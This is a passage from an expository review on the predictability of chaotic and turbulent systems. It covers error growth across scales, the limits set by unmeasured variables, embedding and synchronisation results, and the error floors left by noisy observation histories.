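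Leung and colleagues tested the extrapolation and found that it narrowly failed. Each halving of scale multiplied the saturation time by about 0.97 in Lorenz's model and about 0.85 in five pairs of direct simulations of two-dimensional flow. Because both factors are below 1, they imply a ceiling on forecast time, at roughly 30 times the longest saturation time in the sum for Lorenz's model and 6.5 times for the simulations. The difference suggests that Lorenz's model is a poor guide in this borderline case. For the k^(−5/3) spectrum, Leung and colleagues reproduced Lorenz's result.

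### A growth rate for each size of error

An ordinary Lyapunov exponent cannot describe errors that slow down as they grow. In the 1990s Erik Aurell and colleagues introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which gives a separate growth rate for each size of error δ. As Boffetta and colleagues describe the procedure, one follows two trajectories that start a distance δ apart, records the time τ until they are rδ apart (r is often 2), moves them back to a distance δ, and repeats. The exponent is

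λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨τ(δ)⟩

where the brackets stand for the average over many repetitions. For very small δ it equals the ordinary Lyapunov exponent.

Even in a small system, small and large errors can grow at very different rates. Boffetta and colleagues couple a variable that simply rotates to a chaotic one with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, using a coupling strength of 10⁻⁵. An infinitesimal error in the coupled system doubles at every step. But once the chaotic variable is unpredictable, it affects the rotating one only as weak noise, and the error in the rotation grows with the square root of time. The rotation therefore remains predictable for on the order of 10¹⁰ steps. Similarly, a system of two planets and an asteroid is chaotic, but if the asteroid is light enough, astronomers can forecast the planets' motion for a very long time.

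In turbulence, an eddy's speed is proportional to its size to the power 1/3 and its turnover time to its size to the power 2/3, so the turnover time is proportional to the square of the speed. If an error of δ metres per second grows at the pace of eddies with that speed, λ(δ) is proportional to 1/δ². Adding up the time spent at each size gives a horizon

T ∝ Δ² − δ²

for an initial error δ and a tolerance Δ. An initial error of a tenth of the tolerance already allows 99% of the longest possible forecast. Reducing the error to a hundredth of the tolerance adds less than 1%, whereas the logarithmic formula would double the horizon.

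In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), Valadão, Aurell and colleagues confirmed the 1/δ² law in a shell model, a drastically simplified model of a fluid that represents the motion at each scale with one complex number. They used two viscosities, one a hundred times the other. For errors larger than the speed of the smallest eddies, the growth rate was the same at both viscosities and fell as 1/δ². For smaller errors, it levelled off at the Lyapunov exponent, which was higher in the less viscous fluid.

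Simulations of the full Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow show the same tendency over a much narrower range of scales. Budanur and Kantz (2022), in *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*, simulated a three-dimensional flow on grids of different spacing, some fine enough to resolve the smallest eddies and others too coarse. Tiny errors grew faster on finer grids, at a rate proportional to the grid spacing to the power −0.32. An estimate based only on turnover times gives a power of −2/3, so refining the grid sped up error growth less than that estimate predicts.

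Budanur and Kantz then asked how fine a grid a forecaster should use if the initial error is proportional to the grid spacing. They found that the forecast lasts longest when the initial error is about 1/23 of the tolerance, and that a finer grid than this shortens it. This optimum is doubtful for real forecasts because their calculation keeps the fast growth rate of the smallest eddies until the error reaches the tolerance. In Lorenz's argument, that fast growth ends when the smallest eddies saturate, so a finer grid eventually stops lengthening the forecast but doesn't shorten it.

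### Chaotic systems stacked in a hierarchy

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, showed that the ceiling does not depend on the details of fluid motion. They assumed only that the growth rate rises as a power of the shrinking error, λ(δ) = aδ^(−b), with a and b positive. An error that starts at δ₀ then grows as

δ(t) = (δ₀^b + abt)^(1/b)

and reaches the tolerance Δ after a time (Δ^b − δ₀^b)/(ab). As δ₀ goes to zero, this time approaches Δ^b/(ab), which is finite. Turbulence has b = 2.

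Brisch and Kantz build systems that behave this way by stacking copies of one chaotic system, each smaller and faster than the one above, and weakly coupling neighbouring levels. A tiny error first grows at the rate of the fastest level. When the error saturates at that level, it is still tiny compared with the levels above, and it then grows at the rate of the next fastest level. Their example has five levels, each a copy of a system that Lorenz devised in 1996, a ring of variables under a constant driving force. Each level is a tenth the size of the one above it and twice as fast. The measured growth rate halved whenever the error grew tenfold, as designed, so b is ln 2/ln 10, or about 0.30. An initial error of a tenth of the tolerance then gives half the longest possible forecast, and a hundredth of the tolerance gives three quarters. Brisch and Kantz also found power-law growth in published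 results from a weather model.

With only five levels, the growth rate cannot exceed that of the fastest level. Once the error is smaller than this level, the logarithmic formula applies again and the strict ceiling disappears. A strict ceiling requires infinitely many levels, each smaller and faster than the last. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times*, an earlier study of coupled chaotic maps, reports error growth that fits a power law although it comes from a few exponential stages, each ending in saturation. A power-law fit over a limited range is therefore evidence of several time scales, but not of infinitely many.

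### The theorem that seems to forbid a ceiling

Lorenz derived his ceiling from an equation for two-dimensional flow, yet mathematicians have proved that two-dimensional Navier-Stokes flow depends continuously on its initial state. The proof, which goes back to Olga Ladyzhenskaya, gives an inequality of the form

error at time t ≤ C(T) × initial error, for all t up to T

where C(T) does not depend on the size of the initial error. A forecaster who wants an error below Δ at time T needs only an initial error below Δ/C(T). Since this works for any T, the system has no ceiling at all, whatever its energy spectrum.

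Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by examining the size of C(T), which grows exponentially with the squared velocity gradients in the flow, added up over time and divided by the viscosity. Integrating k²E(k) over all the wavenumbers present gives the squared gradients. With a k^(−5/3) spectrum, this integral grows as the highest wavenumber to the power 4/3, so C(T) grows exponentially as the forecaster includes finer scales. The initial error comes from the scales still left out and shrinks only as a power of the highest wavenumber included, so the guaranteed bound gets worse as the measurements improve.

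This continues until the measurements reach the scales where viscosity smooths the flow. The gradients then stop increasing, C(T) settles at a fixed but enormous value, and the theorem becomes useful again. Leung and colleagues conclude that the flow can in principle be predicted indefinitely far ahead, but that prediction has a finite limit in practice because atmospheric models are at least seven orders of magnitude too coarse to resolve the viscous scales. For spectra steeper than k^(−3), the gradients converge even without viscosity, and there is no such limit. At exactly k^(−3), their argument suggests a finite limit, contrary to Lorenz's extrapolation, and they leave the disagreement unresolved.

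The inequality sets only an upper limit on the error, so a huge C(T) means that a good forecast is not guaranteed, but it does not prove that the forecast fails. The support for that claim comes from Lorenz's argument and the simulations. The reconciliation shows that neither contradicts the theorem.

Palmer describes the same situation as a singular limit, in which the value at zero differs from the value approached on the way to zero. In an example he borrows from the physicist Michael Berry, the smaller the piece of maggot you find in a bitten apple, the more of the maggot you have eaten, but if you find none, you may have eaten none. Likewise, as the initial error shrinks, the horizon approaches a finite time, but with no error the forecast could run forever. Palmer adds that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved that three-dimensional Navier-Stokes flow has this property. The theorem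 covers only two dimensions, and the question for three is related to the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem on whether smooth, unique solutions exist.

### What a real fluid allows

A real fluid has some viscosity, so it has a smallest eddy and a finite Lyapunov exponent. Velocity errors smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies grow exponentially, and a forecaster can in principle extend the forecast as far as desired by reducing them further. How much they must be reduced depends on the Reynolds number Re, which is the speed of the largest eddies times their size, divided by the viscosity. David Ruelle estimated in 1979 that the Lyapunov exponent of a turbulent flow is about √Re/T₀, where T₀ is the turnover time of the largest eddies. Extending the forecast by T₀ therefore requires an initial error smaller by a factor of e^√Re.

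The Reynolds number for the lowest kilometre of air is about 230 million, and its square root is about 15,000. With Ruelle's estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, five more minutes of forecast would require measurements about 10^6,500 times more precise. Simulations suggest an exponent about an eighth as large, which agrees with the results of Budanur and Kantz, but the measurements would still need to be about 10^800 times more precise.

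A forecaster who kept improving the measurements would eventually have to measure the random motion of molecules, which the Navier-Stokes equations leave out. A more complete version of the equations, due to Landau and Lifshitz, represents this motion as a small random stress, usually called thermal noise. In classical physics the molecules follow deterministic laws, so the noise stands for hidden variables, namely the positions and velocities of the molecules, which nobody can measure in a volume of air. Figures used by Bandak and colleagues imply that, at the scale of the smallest eddies, the velocity fluctuations from thermal noise are about 6,000 times smaller than the eddies' own speed. An error that small needs about nine Lyapunov times, or one to two seconds, to grow to that speed. A forecaster who knew everything about the air except the thermal noise would therefore gain only one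 to two seconds over one who could measure down to the smallest eddies.

Valadão and colleagues tested this by starting two copies of their shell model from exactly the same state and giving them different thermal noise. The difference between the copies grew very fast at first, then at the rate set by the Lyapunov exponent, and finally following the same 1/δ² law as in the model without noise.

They also examined a disturbance confined to scales below the smallest eddies, as a stand-in for the butterfly. Viscosity shrank it at first, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. Without thermal noise it eventually recovered and grew exponentially, so a butterfly could in theory change the weather. With thermal noise, the disturbance could shrink until nobody could distinguish its effect from that of the molecules. (In air near the ground a real butterfly is much larger than the smallest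 eddies, so the result applies to disturbances far smaller than a wing.)

### Spontaneous stochasticity

In some models of turbulent flow, randomness remains even as the viscosity and the noise both shrink towards zero. Repeated runs from the same initial state still spread over a definite range of outcomes, an effect called spontaneous stochasticity.

It is possible because the equations that remain at zero viscosity, the Euler equations, can have many solutions from the same initial state. The motion of two specks of dust in turbulent air gives a simpler example. The speed at which they separate is proportional to the cube root of their distance r. In suitable units,

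dr/dt = r^(1/3)

If the specks start at the same point, the equation allows them to stay together forever (r = 0), separate immediately as r = (2t/3)^(3/2), or stay together for a while and then separate. The solution is not unique because the cube root is infinitely steep at zero. With some viscosity, the separation speed at very small distances is proportional to r, so two specks that start together stay together.

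The outcome depends on how noise and viscosity approach zero. If the noise vanishes first, viscosity keeps the solution unique and the limit is deterministic. If the viscosity vanishes first, the noise determines which of the many solutions occurs, and the spread of outcomes remains however weak the noise becomes. When both vanish together, Bandak and colleagues estimate that the limit is random unless the noise shrinks faster than about e^(−√Re), the same factor as before. Thermal noise shrinks far more slowly than this.

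To test whether thermal noise alone is enough, they ran a shell model many times from the same initial state, changing only the noise. At a chosen scale, the distribution of speeds settled to a broad shape as the Reynolds number increased. The speeds varied by four to five orders of magnitude more than thermal noise could cause directly at that scale. Two kinds of noise gave the same distribution, and without noise there was no spread. The randomness spread as a front from the smallest scales to larger ones, much as Lorenz had described. Above about 10 centimetres, each scale became random after about 3.4 of its own turnover times, close to the 2.7 from the simple sum. For the kilometre-wide eddies, that is about 17 minutes.

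Bandak and colleagues used a shell model because simulations of the full equations with thermal noise had reached Reynolds numbers of only about 500, far below the 230 million of their example. A shell model has no spatial structure, and they say their conclusion still needs confirmation for real fluids. In *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025), Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev used a model closer to a real fluid. They kept the three-dimensional equations but allowed only a sparse set of wavenumbers, spaced by constant ratios, and again found distributions that stayed broad as viscosity and noise decreased. According to *RG theory of spontaneous stochasticity for Sabra model of turbulence* (2025), simulations of the full equations have shown the effect in two-dimensional flows that start from a vortex sheet, a thin layer across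 which the velocity jumps.

*Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025) reports rigorous proofs for several toy models but only indirect support for the idea from laboratory experiments. Experimenters can produce high Reynolds numbers, but they have trouble tracking enough initially close particles for long enough to see whether the initial distance stops mattering. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) concludes that a full understanding for the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations is not yet possible.

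## What unmeasured variables cost, and when the past can replace them

If perfect instruments measure only some of a system's variables, a forecast from a single reading has an error floor that no model can remove. Past readings can lower this floor because hidden variables influence the measured ones, as the velocity of a weight on a spring changes its position. A system is observable if the measured variables, followed over time, determine the hidden ones. For an observable system, perfect measurements over time lower the floor to zero.

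### Working out the Lorenz state from x

Take a forecaster who knows the Lorenz equations and measures only x, continuously and without error. The record of x also gives its rate of change ẋ and all its higher derivatives. The first equation, ẋ = σ(y − x), then gives

y = x + ẋ/σ

With y known at every moment, ẏ is known too, and the second equation, ẏ = x(ρ − z) − y, gives

z = ρ − (ẏ + y)/x

For example, if x = 5, ẋ = 20 and ẍ = 130 at the classical parameters, then y = 7, ẏ = 33 and z = 20. So x and its first two derivatives determine the whole state, and the equations then determine all later states.

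The formula for z fails at x = 0, which x passes through whenever the trajectory changes sides. There z drops out of the second equation, because it acts on y only through the product xz. The forecaster can get around this by working out the state a moment earlier and running the equations forward, or by using the third derivative of x. Ozan and Wynn (2026), in *A sliding mode observer perspective on chaos synchronisation of turbulent flows*, find that the third-derivative method fails only where x and y are both zero. From such a state, x and y stay at zero forever while z decays without affecting them, but a typical trajectory never gets there.

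Measuring only y also works. According to Ozan and Wynn, y and its first two derivatives leave three candidate values for x, and the third derivative identifies the right one.

### Why z leaves two possible states

If x and y both change sign, every term in the first two Lorenz equations changes sign, while the product xy in the third stays the same. So if (x, y, z) obeys the equations, (−x, −y, z) does too. Trajectories starting at (5, 7, 20) and (−5, −7, 20) therefore always have opposite x and y but the same z, so no record of z, however long or precise, can distinguish them.

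The record of z still determines nearly everything except the sign of x. The third equation gives the product xy as ż + βz, and further derivatives of z generally give x² and y². A single measurement of x would supply the missing bit for the whole record.

Over the long run the system visits mirror-image states equally often, so the two candidates are equally likely. The guess of x with the smallest expected squared error is their mean, which is zero at every lead time. The floor is the long-run average of x². Since d(x²)/dt = 2σ(xy − x²) and the average rate of change of x² is zero, the averages of x² and xy are equal. By the same reasoning, the third equation makes the average of xy equal to β times the average of z. The average of z is about 23.5, so the floor is about 63, which corresponds to a typical error of 7.9. This is the full climatological variance of x, so even a perfect record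 of z does not reduce the expected squared error of a single-value forecast of x.

Both candidate states, however, lead to the same future z, so the error floor for z is zero at any forecast horizon. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) calls this situation functional observability, meaning that the measurements determine a chosen quantity even though they may not determine the whole state.

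In *Reservoir observer enhanced with residual calibration and attention mechanism*, Liu, Xiao and Chu (2026) trained a type of neural network to infer hidden variables from measured ones. Given z of the Lorenz system, their improved network inferred x² and y², rather than x and y, with mean squared errors of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for x² and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for y².

They also tried the Rössler system, another chaotic system with three variables:

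dx/dt = −y − z

dy/dt = x + ay

dz/dt = b + z(x − c)

A standard network inferred x from z with a mean squared error of 14.6, and the improved network reduced this to 0.13. Here z does determine the other variables, since x = c + (ż − b)/z and y = −ẋ − z, so the lowest achievable error is zero and the whole 14.6 was model error. The inference is difficult because the formula for x divides by z, which is small for much of each circuit.

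Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to low transfer entropy from z to x and y, meaning that z's past adds little to the prediction of either variable beyond what that variable's own past provides. Transfer entropy was low in both systems, so a low value doesn't show whether an error is irreducible, as it is for x in the Lorenz system, or whether a better method could remove it.

### The observability-rank condition

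For a general system, let p stand for the measured variables and q for the hidden ones:

dp/dt = f(p, q)

dq/dt = g(p, q)

Differentiating the first equation repeatedly, and substituting f and g for the rates of change each time, gives every time derivative of p as a function of the present state. The partial derivatives of p and its first n time derivatives with respect to all the state variables form a matrix. The observability-rank condition holds at a state if, for some n, the rank of this matrix equals the number of state variables. Any small change in the state then changes p or at least one of those time derivatives.

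For the Lorenz system with x measured, the matrix for x, ẋ and ẍ is triangular, with 1, σ and −σx on the diagonal, so it has full rank unless x = 0. Derivatives beyond the (N − 1)th add nothing new in a linear system with N variables, but they can in a nonlinear system, as the third derivative of x does in the Lorenz system.

In *Formulation and Learning Of The Forecasting Problem*, Calvello, Carlson and colleagues (2026) prove that the past of p determines its future where the condition holds. Around any state that satisfies the condition, there is a region of starting states for which a continuous rule turns the record of p into the full state, and therefore into a forecast of p. Because the rule is continuous, a slightly different record gives only a slightly different forecast. They also prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can approximate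 the rule as closely as desired. The proofs assume that p is measured continuously and without noise.

The guarantee is local because it compares only states within the region, and the proof does not give the region's size. When z is measured in the Lorenz system, the matrix for z, ż and z̈ has full rank except where σy² = (ρ − z)x², so nearly every state satisfies the condition. No other state near (5, 7, 20) produces the same record of z, but the mirror image at (−5, −7, 20) does, and a local theorem cannot rule that out. *Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (2018) reports a similar failure in an observability index that is computed from the equations and ignores this symmetry. A statistic computed from simulated data detected the symmetry.

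When the forecaster measures x, the explicit formulas for y and z hold for every state with x ≠ 0, so Calvello and colleagues can extend their result to all of those states. For larger systems, they leave open whether the result holds globally.

### Learning the hidden variables from data

Calvello and colleagues trained a transformer on 10,000 simulated stretches of the Lorenz system, each five time units long, to reconstruct y and z from x. The median relative error (the size of the error divided by that of the true signal) was 0.0014, and the largest in 2,000 test cases was 0.0089.

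They then trained the same kind of network to reconstruct x and y from z. The network learned to output roughly zero, so its median relative error was 1. Zero is the best guess under squared error, so a larger network or more data would not have helped.

For forecasting, a network received two time units of x and predicted the next two, about 1.8 Lyapunov times. It received no y or z values, even in training. The median relative error was 0.0054 and the mean was 0.0127. In the worst case, the forecast went to the wrong side of the attractor. This task took 200,000 training stretches, twenty times as many as the reconstruction.

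They also used Lorenz's 1996 model, a ring of 40 variables. With 10 of them hidden, the median reconstruction error was 0.022. In the worst test case, the reconstruction was visibly wrong for only the first time unit.

### Takens' theorem

Instruments usually take readings at intervals, which do not give exact derivatives. In 1981 Floris Takens proved that a list of successive readings can replace them. Let φ be the rule that advances the state s by one time step, and let h(s) be the measured quantity. The delay vector consists of k successive readings:

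(h(s), h(φ(s)), …, h(φᵏ⁻¹(s)))

Takens assumed that the possible states form a smooth, bounded space of dimension d, and that φ, its inverse and h are smooth. As *On the regularity of time-delayed embeddings with self-intersections* (2025) states his result, if k > 2d, the delay vectors form an embedding of the states for generic choices of φ and h, meaning that different states have different delay vectors and the map from vector back to state is smooth. Each delay vector therefore determines the next reading, so a forecaster can in principle learn to predict a quantity from its own past without knowing what the hidden variables are or how many there are.

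The factor of two arises because a pair of states is described by 2d numbers, d for each state. For the two states to share a delay vector, these numbers must satisfy k equations. When k is greater than 2d, a solution exists only by coincidence. For the same reason, a curve scribbled on paper usually crosses itself, while a bent wire in a room almost never does.

In 1991 Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli replaced the dimension of the state space with the box-counting dimension of the attractor, which need not be a whole number. For the Lorenz attractor it is about 2.06, so five readings are enough, instead of the seven required when using the three dimensions of the state space. They also replaced "generic" with a stronger condition, because a generic set can still have probability zero. They showed that adding a random smooth perturbation to any measured quantity gives a suitable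 one with probability one.

Their theorem applies only if not too many states lie on short periodic orbits. If the system has a loop whose period equals the time between readings, each state on the loop gives k identical readings. The loop's delay vectors therefore lie on a line segment, and since a loop cannot map onto a segment without overlaps, some different states share a delay vector.

Fewer readings are enough if the forecaster accepts failures that have probability zero. Shroer, Sauer, Ott and Yorke conjectured in 1998 that the number of readings, k, only has to exceed the attractor's dimension, and *On the Shroer-Sauer-Ott-Yorke predictability conjecture for time-delay embeddings* (2021) proves a general version. For the Lorenz attractor this means three readings. Some pairs of states may still share a delay vector, but a typical trajectory never lands exactly on such a state.

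These theorems cover almost every measured quantity, but they do not guarantee that a particular instrument works, and z in the Lorenz system is one of the exceptions. An instrument that measured z + 0.01x would typically be good enough, although recovering the sign of x would depend on the 0.01x term, which is so small that slight noise could hide it.

Choi (2026), in *A Takens Embedding under Stochastic Coordinate Erasure*, gives the same warning about sensor networks with gaps in their records. For typical sensors and a system without short periodic orbits, any 2d + 1 surviving readings determine the state, as long as the forecaster knows which sensors they came from. Near a periodic orbit, that many readings may not be enough, depending on which sensors took them and when. For example, if one component of the state doubles at each step and another doubles and changes sign, both have quadrupled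 after two steps. One sensor read at steps 0 and 2 therefore cannot separate them, but two different sensors read at those times usually can.

### Synchronisation

A forecaster who knows the equations can recover the hidden variables without computing derivatives or inverting a delay map. In 1990 Louis Pecora and Thomas Carroll showed that a copy of a chaotic system can settle into step with the original if some of the original's variables drive it. For the Lorenz system, start a simulation of the y and z equations from any values and feed in the true x as it arrives. The errors in y and z, written u and v, obey

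du/dt = −u − xv

dv/dt = xu − βv

Multiplying the first equation by u and the second by v and adding them cancels the terms containing x:

½ d(u² + v²)/dt = −u² − βv² ≤ −(u² + v²)

Ozan and Wynn show that the total error √(u² + v²) therefore shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ, so after ten time units it is at least 22,000 times smaller. Without the incoming x, a small error would grow roughly 9,000-fold in the same time.

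If y drives the copy, the error in x shrinks as e^(−σt), and the error in z then decays too. Driving the copy with z fails because, once z is given, the equations for x and y are linear. Any multiple of a solution is then also a solution, so a copy that starts at twice the true x and y stays at twice their values. Short proofs like these are useful because the literature on synchronising the Lorenz equations mixes true and false claims, as Balmforth, Tresser and colleagues (1997) warned in *Master-slave synchronization and the Lorenz equations*.

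Measurements may contain enough information to recover the full state even when a copy of the model fed with them fails to synchronise. Ozan and Wynn studied a model of turbulent shear flow with nine variables. Feeding five or more of them into a copy of the model recovered the rest, but with four or fewer the copy failed from some starting states. They then learned a map from the history of the measured variables to the full state, and report that estimates from this map can converge even with four measured variables.

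Ciprian Foias and Giovanni Prodi found a related property of two-dimensional fluid flow in 1967. If two flows under the same forcing converge in a finite number of large-scale components, called determining modes, they also converge in all the others. Viscosity damps small eddies so strongly that the larger ones determine their motion. In simulations of three-dimensional turbulence that Ozan and Wynn review, this holds for eddies smaller than about 20 times the dissipation length, the scale at which viscosity takes over. In the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, that threshold is about a centimetre. To recover the smaller eddies this way, a forecaster would have to track every larger one continuously.

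### How many variables a forecaster has to measure

Law, Sanz-Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Filter Accuracy For the Lorenz 96 Model*, asked how much of a larger chaotic system a forecaster must measure. Each variable in Lorenz's 1996 ring obeys

du_j/dt = u_{j−1}(u_{j+1} − u_{j−2}) − u_j + F

They proved that measuring two of every three variables, continuously and without noise, is enough to recover the rest. When every third variable is hidden, the equation for a hidden u_j contains no other hidden variable. An error in the estimate of u_j therefore enters the equation only through the term −u_j, so it shrinks as e⁻ᵗ.

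In simulations with 60 variables and slight measurement noise, measuring two thirds of the variables was more than necessary. A simple method that corrects the running forecast with fixed weights recovered the state from measurements of 36 variables but had only marginal success with 24. The extended Kalman filter, which adjusts its weights according to how errors are growing, worked well with the same 24. The number of variables a forecaster needs to measure in practice therefore depends on the method as well as the system.

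Law and colleagues also changed the measurements at each step, choosing the combinations of variables in which errors were about to grow fastest. The simple method then needed only nine measurements at a time and the Kalman filter about six, although the system has 19 positive Lyapunov exponents. Fewer measurements than directions of error growth can be enough because the running forecast carries information from one step to the next. Law and colleagues do not currently consider this scheme practical for weather forecasting.

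### When there are too many hidden variables

In a fluid, the hidden variables may outnumber the measured ones so heavily that nobody could reconstruct them. It is still possible to eliminate them from the equations, at a price. Suppose there is one measured variable p and one hidden variable q:

dp/dt = ap + bq

dq/dt = cp − kq

Solving the second equation for q and substituting the result into the first gives

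dp/dt = a p(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) p(s) ds + b e^(−kt) q(0)

The integral is a memory term. The hidden variable q responds to earlier values of p and later affects p, so the rate of change of p depends on past values of p as well as the present one. The last term contains the unknown starting value of q. A forecaster can find q(0) from the initial rate of change of p if q is the only hidden variable. When there are billions of hidden variables, the last term becomes a sum of unrelated contributions that nobody can separate, and it behaves like random noise even though the full system is deterministic.

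The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori developed in statistical physics in the 1960s, rewrites the equations of nonlinear systems in the same form, with one term for the present values of the measured variables, one for their past values (the memory) and one for noise. The rewriting is exact, but the memory term is usually as hard to compute as the original equations are to solve, so it has to be approximated. If the hidden variables change much faster than the measured ones, the memory is brief and can be left out, as physicists do when they represent molecular motion in a fluid as thermal noise. Turbulence has eddies across a continuous range of sizes and speeds, so no gap separates fast variables from slow ones, and the memory lasts.

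Spitzer, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations*, measured the spread of futures that hidden eddies cause. For each of five simulated systems, including flows and waves, they fixed the large-scale features of a starting state, filled in the fine detail in many different ways, and computed what followed. A forecaster who sees only the large-scale features cannot narrow this spread, but can try to describe it correctly. Neural networks trained to generate possible futures in a single step failed to describe it correctly in four of the five systems. For one flow, each generated future looked realistic, but their average had lost its large-scale structure and their spread was almost the same everywhere.

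In those four systems, forecasting in several shorter steps reduced the error by a factor of 2.3 to 5.7. Too many steps increased the error again, because each step started only from the latest large-scale features and discarded the memory. In the real system, the same hidden eddies keep pushing the flow in the same direction for a while, but the stepwise forecast draws new eddies at random for each step, so their pushes partly cancel. If a persistent push would produce a spread of T over the whole forecast, S independent pushes would produce a spread of only about T/√S, so a forecast in 100 steps would show about a tenth of the true uncertainty. Spitzer and colleagues prove that also giving every step the original observation removes this error if each step is otherwise exact, though the steps may then be harder to learn.

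## What a short, noisy history leaves unknown about the present

Perfect measurements of an observable system can lower the error floor to zero, but real readings contain noise and observation windows are finite. A forecaster with the correct model can still use old readings, because the model relates each past state to the present one. Unlike repeated measurements of a fixed distance, however, a long series of readings from a chaotic system does not average out the noise in the directions along which errors grow.

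### The floor in one dimension

Take a system with a single variable that changes by a fixed factor a at each step:

x(n+1) = a·x(n)

The forecaster knows a and takes a reading of x at every step. Each reading has an independent random error with variance s², and the forecaster knows nothing else about x.

To turn a reading from j steps ago into an estimate of the present state, the forecaster multiplies it by a^j. This multiplies its error by a^j as well, so the estimate has a variance of a^(2j)·s². The best way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. The precision of the combined estimate is then the sum of the separate precisions. For n readings, this is

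(1/s²) × (1 + 1/a² + 1/a⁴ + … + 1/a^(2(n−1)))

If a is greater than 1, the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − 1/a²) as the window grows. The variance of the estimate of the present state therefore approaches

s²(1 − 1/a²)

and a longer history cannot reduce it further. If a = 1, the sum is n and the variance is s²/n, the usual rule for averaging. If a is between 0 and 1, old readings are worth more than new ones, because the system shrinks their errors, and the variance falls exponentially towards zero. The table gives the variance in units of s².

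| Readings | a = 2 (growing) | a = 1 (neutral) | a = 1/2 (contracting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.333 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.753 | 0.25 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.1 | 0.000003 |
| Endless | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

When a = 2, an endless record gives only as much information about the present state as one and a third readings of it. It reduces the typical error from s to 0.87s, which extends a forecast by about a fifth of a step.

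The column for a = 2 also describes the doubling map, provided the noise is small compared with the interval. If the instrument instead reports the first ten binary digits of the state exactly, earlier readings add no information about the present state beyond what the latest reading gives. The map drops the first digit at each step, and the new reading already includes the other nine digits of the previous one.

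Each later reading, by contrast, reveals one more digit of an earlier state, so someone looking back can know a past state of the doubling map far more precisely than a forecaster could at the time. However, *Denoising Deterministic Time Series* proves that a procedure can recover a deterministic series from noisy readings under fairly restrictive conditions on the noise, but that no procedure can do so under more general conditions.

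Taking readings more often lowers the floor, but lengthening the window does not. If readings are a time Δt apart and errors grow at the rate λ, an error grows by a factor of a = e^(λΔt) between readings. For small Δt, the floor is about 2λΔt·s², where s² is the variance of the error in a single reading. This is the same as if the forecaster averaged all the readings from the last half Lyapunov time. Taking readings ten times as often reduces the error by a factor of √10 and extends the forecast by about 1.15 Lyapunov times, half the gain from making each reading ten times more precise. This works only if the errors are independent. More frequent readings would not correct a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high.

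### Growing, neutral and contracting directions

Most systems have several variables, and errors grow in some directions and shrink in others. The Kalman filter is the standard way to combine a model with noisy readings. It runs the model forward to the time of the next reading, then uses that reading to correct the forecast. The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the forecast and the reading are. For a linear system with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, no method gives a smaller expected squared error.

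*Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace* (Bocquet, Gurumoorthy and colleagues, 2016) analyses how the filter's uncertainty changes in such a system when the model is perfect. Its central formula has the same form as the sum above, with matrices in place of numbers. The precision of the current estimate is the precision of the initial knowledge plus the precision of every reading, both carried forward by the model.

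In a contracting direction, the variance shrinks at least as fast as e^(2λk) after k steps, where λ is the negative Lyapunov exponent for that direction. This happens even if the instruments never measure the direction, because the system itself removes the error. In a neutral direction that the instruments keep measuring equally well, the variance falls like 1/k. In the growing directions, it settles to values that do not depend on how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. (These are variances just before each new reading. In the example with a = 2, the variance is 3s² before a reading and 0.75s² after it.)

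The Lorenz system has one growing, one neutral and one shrinking direction. The neutral direction runs along the trajectory, so an error in that direction makes the forecast slightly early or late. A long observation window gradually corrects this timing error and very quickly determines the state's position in the shrinking direction, across the thin sheets of the attractor. The remaining uncertainty lies along the growing direction, where it degrades the forecast most.

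The variance settles in this way only if the readings keep providing information about all the growing and neutral directions and the filter's initial uncertainty includes some error in each of them. If the filter starts with no uncertainty in a growing direction, it never corrects an error there. Weather forecasters often use ensemble versions of the filter, which estimate the uncertainty from perhaps 100 model runs, although the model has far more variables. Bocquet and colleagues' result helps explain how so few runs can be enough, because after enough time the ensemble needs to represent only the directions in which errors do not shrink.

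Bocquet and colleagues illustrated the theory with simulations, including one with Lorenz's 1996 model, a ring of 40 variables, linearised around a trajectory. The filter received 15 random combinations of the variables at each reading, and the results were qualitatively the same when it received only one variable. However, Bocquet and colleagues caution that a linearised model shows little about how a fully nonlinear filter behaves in the long run.

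### Indistinguishable states

Judd and Smith (2001), in *Indistinguishable states I*, asked the same question about nonlinear systems. They showed that even a forecaster with a perfect model and noisy readings going back to the beginning of time cannot determine the present state of a typical chaotic system, because a set of other states could have produced the same record.

To decide whether a state belongs to this set, they compare its past with that of the true state. Let d_t be the distance between the two trajectories at the time t of a past reading. For Gaussian noise with variance s², they calculate

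Q = exp(−Σ d_t² / 4s²)

where the sum covers all past readings. They interpret Q as the probability that the record fails to distinguish the two states. If the trajectories have always been the same distance apart, the sum is infinite and Q is zero, because the evidence keeps accumulating. But every state of a typical chaotic system has others whose trajectories were closer to its own the further back one looks. For these states the sum is finite and Q is positive.

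In the doubling map, two such states that are now a distance d apart were d/2 apart one step ago and d/4 apart the step before. The squared distances add up to 4d²/3, which gives Q = exp(−d²/(3s²)). Two states that differ by s have a 72% chance of remaining indistinguishable, and two that differ by 3s have a 5% chance.

If the noise has a maximum size, a single reading is enough to rule out any state whose trajectory was more than twice that size from the true one at that moment. The set of indistinguishable states is then smaller, but it still contains states other than the true one. Measuring only some of the variables can enlarge the set but cannot shrink it.

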